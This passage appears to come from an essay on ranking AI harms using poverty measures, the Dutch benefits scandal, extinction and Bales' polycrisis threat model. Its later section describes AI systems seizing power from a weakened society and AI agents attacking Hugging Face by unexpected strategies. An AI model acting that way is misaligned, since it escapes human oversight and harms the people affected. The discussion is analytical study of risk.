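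*P* = (1/*n*) × Σ ((*z* − *yᵢ*) / *z*)^*α*

Here *n* is the number of people in the population, *z* is the threshold, and *yᵢ* is the income of person *i*. The sum (Σ) includes only people below the threshold, because everyone else counts as zero. Each person's shortfall is a share of the threshold, so someone with an income of 90 and a threshold of 100 has a shortfall of 0.1. The number *α* decides how much weight deeper shortfalls get:

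- If *α* is 0, everyone below the threshold counts as 1, and the index is the share of people who are poor.
- If *α* is 1, people count in proportion to their shortfall.
- If *α* is 2, the index squares each shortfall, so someone who is twice as far below the threshold counts four times as much.

Suppose a regulator can prevent only one of three equally likely risks. The threshold is an income of 100. In risk A, a software error slightly reduces benefits for 100,000 people. In risk B, a fraud detector wrongly stops payments to 5,000 people. In risk C, 10,000 well-paid professionals lose work to AI. The population is the same in all three cases, so the regulator can leave out 1/*n* and compare the sums.

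| | A: benefits slightly reduced | B: payments stopped | C: professionals lose work |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | 100,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Income before and after | 110 to 90 | 105 to 20 | 1,000 to 700 |
| Total loss | 2.0 million | 0.425 million | 3.0 million |
| Summed shortfall (*α* = 1) | 10,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Squared shortfall (*α* = 2) | 1,000 | 3,200 | 0 |

By total loss, the order is C, A, B. By summed shortfall it is A, B, C, and by squared shortfall it is B, A, C. The professionals in C drop from first to last when the regulator uses a threshold, because none of them falls below it. Whether A or B ranks higher depends on *α*. Squaring reduces each person's shortfall from 0.8 to 0.64 in B, but from 0.1 to 0.01 in A.

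Amartya Sen's work on poverty gives a good argument for squaring the shortfalls. He proposed that a poverty index should rise when a poor person loses income, and also when a poor person gives income to someone who is poor but better off. Counting the poor meets neither condition, and adding up their shortfalls meets only the first. Suppose the poverty line is 100 and someone with an income of 20 gives 10 to someone with 80. Their shortfalls, as fractions of the line, still add up to 1, but the sum of the squares rises from 0.68 to 0.82.

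This doesn't prove that *α* should be exactly 2. In the example, B ranks above A once *α* exceeds about 1.44. At very high values only the worst-off person matters, and the regulator would have to ignore 100,000 people to help one who was slightly poorer. Choosing *α* is a moral judgement, and a regulator should publish the value it uses and test others.

The threshold is just as important. If it were 120, everyone in A and B would have been poor to begin with. The increase in squared shortfall would then be about 5,600 for A and 3,400 for B, so A would come first. Probabilities can also change the order. With the original threshold, A would rank above B on squared shortfall if A were more than 3.2 times as likely as B.

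Changing the categories can also change the order, even under the same rule. Suppose the benefit reductions in A come from four different software faults, each affecting 25,000 people, and a cause-based taxonomy lists the faults separately. Each fault has a summed shortfall of 2,500, so B comes first with 4,000. A regulator who combined the faults because they do the same damage would put A first. Combining them makes sense if one measure would prevent all four. If each fault needs its own repair, the separate figures are a better guide to what to repair next.

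### Losing several things at once

Income has a unit that people can add and square, but many needs don't. A survey can establish that a parent has no safe home, but saying that the home is 40% below the threshold would be meaningless. Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, deal with this by counting deprivations. An assessor sets a cutoff for each area of life and counts the areas in which a person is below it. The assessor also decides how many deprivations make someone poor, a number called *k*.

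If *k* is 1, a single deprivation is enough to count someone as poor, so a long list of areas can make most of the population poor. If *k* equals the number of areas, someone who lacks everything except good health doesn't count as poor. Alkire and Foster therefore suggest a value in between. For example, a 1985 study of poverty in Britain required three deprivations out of 26, and UNICEF's 2003 report on children in extreme poverty required two.

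The method suits the Dutch benefits scandal, in which families often suffered several losses. Since September 2020, municipalities have offered affected families support in five areas alongside compensation, and by December 2025 they had drawn up 23,675 support plans, according to *Bestuurlijke afspraken Brede ondersteuning en Spuk* (2025). Gemeente Ridderkerk's *Hernieuwde Beleidsregels Brede Ondersteuning Toeslagenaffaire*, one municipality's policy, sets a goal for each area that could serve as a cutoff:

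| Area | Ridderkerk's goal | Someone who might be below it |
|---|---|---|
| Finances | Being able to run a financially healthy household | A parent with a debt of €40,000 |
| Family | Living together and growing up in a safe environment where children can develop | A parent whose child is in care |
| Work | At least a basic qualification, or lasting participation in work | A parent who lost a job and can't find another |
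| Housing | A safe and affordable home | A family facing eviction |
| Care | Wellbeing based on physical and mental health | A parent with untreated depression |

Janet, the indebted and depressed mother in The Hague who lost her son to the care system, was deprived in at least three areas: finances, family and care. A record of her debt alone would leave out family and care.

Suppose five parents have one, one, two, three and four deprivations, and *k* is 3. Two of the five, or 40%, are poor. On average, those two are deprived in 70% of the areas. Multiplying 40% by 70% gives the adjusted headcount ratio, 28%. As *The Alkire-Foster Counting Methodology* explains, this ratio reflects both how many people are poor and how intense their poverty is. If the parent with four deprivations suffered a fifth, the share of poor parents would still be 40%, but the adjusted ratio would rise to 32%.

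Counting only people who suffer several deprivations at once can reverse a ranking. One system might leave 10,000 people in debt and do no other damage, while another leaves 2,000 people in debt, homeless, ill and separated from their children. The first causes 10,000 deprivations and the second 8,000. If only the deprivations of people with at least three are counted, the first scores zero and the second still scores 8,000.

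That result is too harsh on the people with debts, since one enormous debt can be worse than three small problems. A regulator could reduce this problem by giving some areas more weight or by using a lower *k*. The method also requires categories that don't overlap. The taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues has three overlapping labels for unemployment. If an assessor counted each label as a separate area, a worker who lost one job would reach a cutoff of three.

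The number of support plans can't replace such a count, because a plan may cover a whole household and doesn't show how many areas were affected. Surveys could provide better data. Van der Grient and Kay (2021) asked possibly affected parents about money, work, housing, family and wellbeing in *Behoeftenonderzoek onder mogelijk gedupeerden van de kinderopvangtoeslag*. An assessor would need each parent's full set of answers, because separate totals don't show how many parents had more than one problem. If 40% of parents had debts and 40% had housing problems, the share with both could be anything from zero to 40%.

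### Extinction and future people

A poverty index can wrongly improve when a poor person dies. Suppose two people in a group of ten each have an income of 50, half the threshold. With *α* at 1, the index is 0.10. If one of them starves, the group has nine members, and the index falls to about 0.06. To avoid this error, an index for AI harms would have to keep the dead in the population and give them the maximum shortfall of 1.

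Even then, someone who had died would count the same as someone alive with no income. Raising *α* wouldn't help, since 1 raised to any power is still 1. Counting deprivations works better, because a dead person has lost everything on the list, while someone with no income may still have friends and a home.

With that correction, extinction still counts as a very large harm under thresholds, because more than 8 billion people would lose everything. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament in which participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. At today's population, that is about 250 million expected deaths. Even a tenth of that chance would mean 25 million, far more people than most recorded incidents have affected. A regulator can therefore treat extinction as a high priority without giving survival lexical priority or counting people who aren't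 alive yet.

The Delphi study's scale undercounts extinction because it gives a million deaths and the end of humanity the same score, although extinction would kill more than 8,000 times as many people. The undercount comes from capping the scale, so it could happen in a cause-based taxonomy or a needs-based one.

If humanity dies out, a measure that only adds up shortfalls would ignore the people who would have lived later, because people who never exist never fall below a threshold. It could even count extinction as a long-run improvement, since an empty world has no hungry people. This is a decisive objection to using total shortfall as the only measure of how well the world is going.

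A defender of needs-based sorting can reply that a list of needs describes what people are owed, and that nobody owes it to a merely possible person to bring them into existence. Philosophers disagree about this. Those who think the loss of future generations would itself be terrible need to add that loss to the taxonomy as a separate consideration. It could go under Doyal and Gough's societal preconditions, since extinction would end the raising of children and the passing on of culture, but those preconditions don't determine how much weight it should have.

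Thresholds do have an advantage when future people will exist but live badly. Suppose a decision about AI leads to a permanent dictatorship and also changes who meets whom, so that different children are born. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that such children can't complain that the decision made them worse off, because without it they would never have lived. But if they have no political freedom, they are below a threshold, and an assessor can count this as harm without comparing their lives with an alternative.

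A mediocre future is harder to classify. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen even if everyone had enough to eat. A future in which people stayed healthy, free and educated forever but never achieved much more would not count as a serious harm under a needs-based taxonomy. It seems reasonable to prioritize preventing deprivation over preventing such a future. Someone who thinks the lost potential matters enormously would disagree, and would need something besides a list of needs to argue for that view.

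### When ordinary harms combine

Ranking risks one at a time assumes that each does the same damage regardless of what else is happening. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explores a scenario in which this is wrong. In it, AI causes several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment, which together do much more damage than they would separately. The combined damage then causes or amounts to an existential catastrophe.

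Bales gives four reasons why the harms could make each other worse:

- Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, which makes it harder for governments to act.
- Responding to one harm uses money and staff that a society needs for others. At the worst points of the Covid pandemic, for example, British health services had little spare capacity.
- Rich people can protect themselves, so those with the most power may have little reason to help. The failure of a public hospital matters less to someone who can pay for a private one.
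- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong and what to do.

These effects could lead to catastrophe by three routes. A few people, companies or countries could gain lasting control over everyone else. People could gradually hand over most decisions to competing AI systems, then find they couldn't take them back. Or a society already divided and dependent on AI could fail to stop AI systems from seizing power, when a healthier society would have stopped them.

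Bales aims only to show that this is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong. Harms can also offset one another, as when a dramatic accident leads to better regulation. The claim that crises make each other worse is fairly convincing, since the mechanisms are familiar from other disasters. The claim that a weakened society could then fall into permanent catastrophe is much more speculative, because societies often recover.

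Some of the paper's assumptions are also out of date. When Bales finished it in February 2025, language models' cyberattack abilities were "rudimentary". Bales also assumed that AI agents wouldn't use radically unexpected strategies to pursue harmless-looking goals. The agents' attack on Hugging Face strengthens the first part of the argument and suggests that this assumption may be too optimistic.

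Any ranking of harms is difficult when the harms combine. Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals would kill 100 people by itself, a false rumour about which hospitals were open would kill nobody by itself, and both together would kill 300. Ranked separately, the rumour would score zero, although stopping it during the attack would save 200 lives.

Assessing products separately against a threshold can miss the harm they cause together. Suppose 100,000 people each have an income of 130, and the threshold for serious harm is 100. Software that raises their rents by 20 leaves each person with 110, and so does software that cuts their wages by 20. Both together leave each person with 90, a summed shortfall of 1,000,000. A regulator who assessed each product separately would find no serious harm in either.

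A needs-based measure can show that these households have reached their limit, but a causal analysis is needed to find out which shocks are likely to occur together. The regulator could then model several risks at once, remove one at a time, and see how much of the shortfall disappears. In the hospital example, the rumour scored zero, but this method would score it much higher. It would also give more weight to disinformation and concentrated power, which weaken a society's response to other harms and which companies almost never mention to investors.
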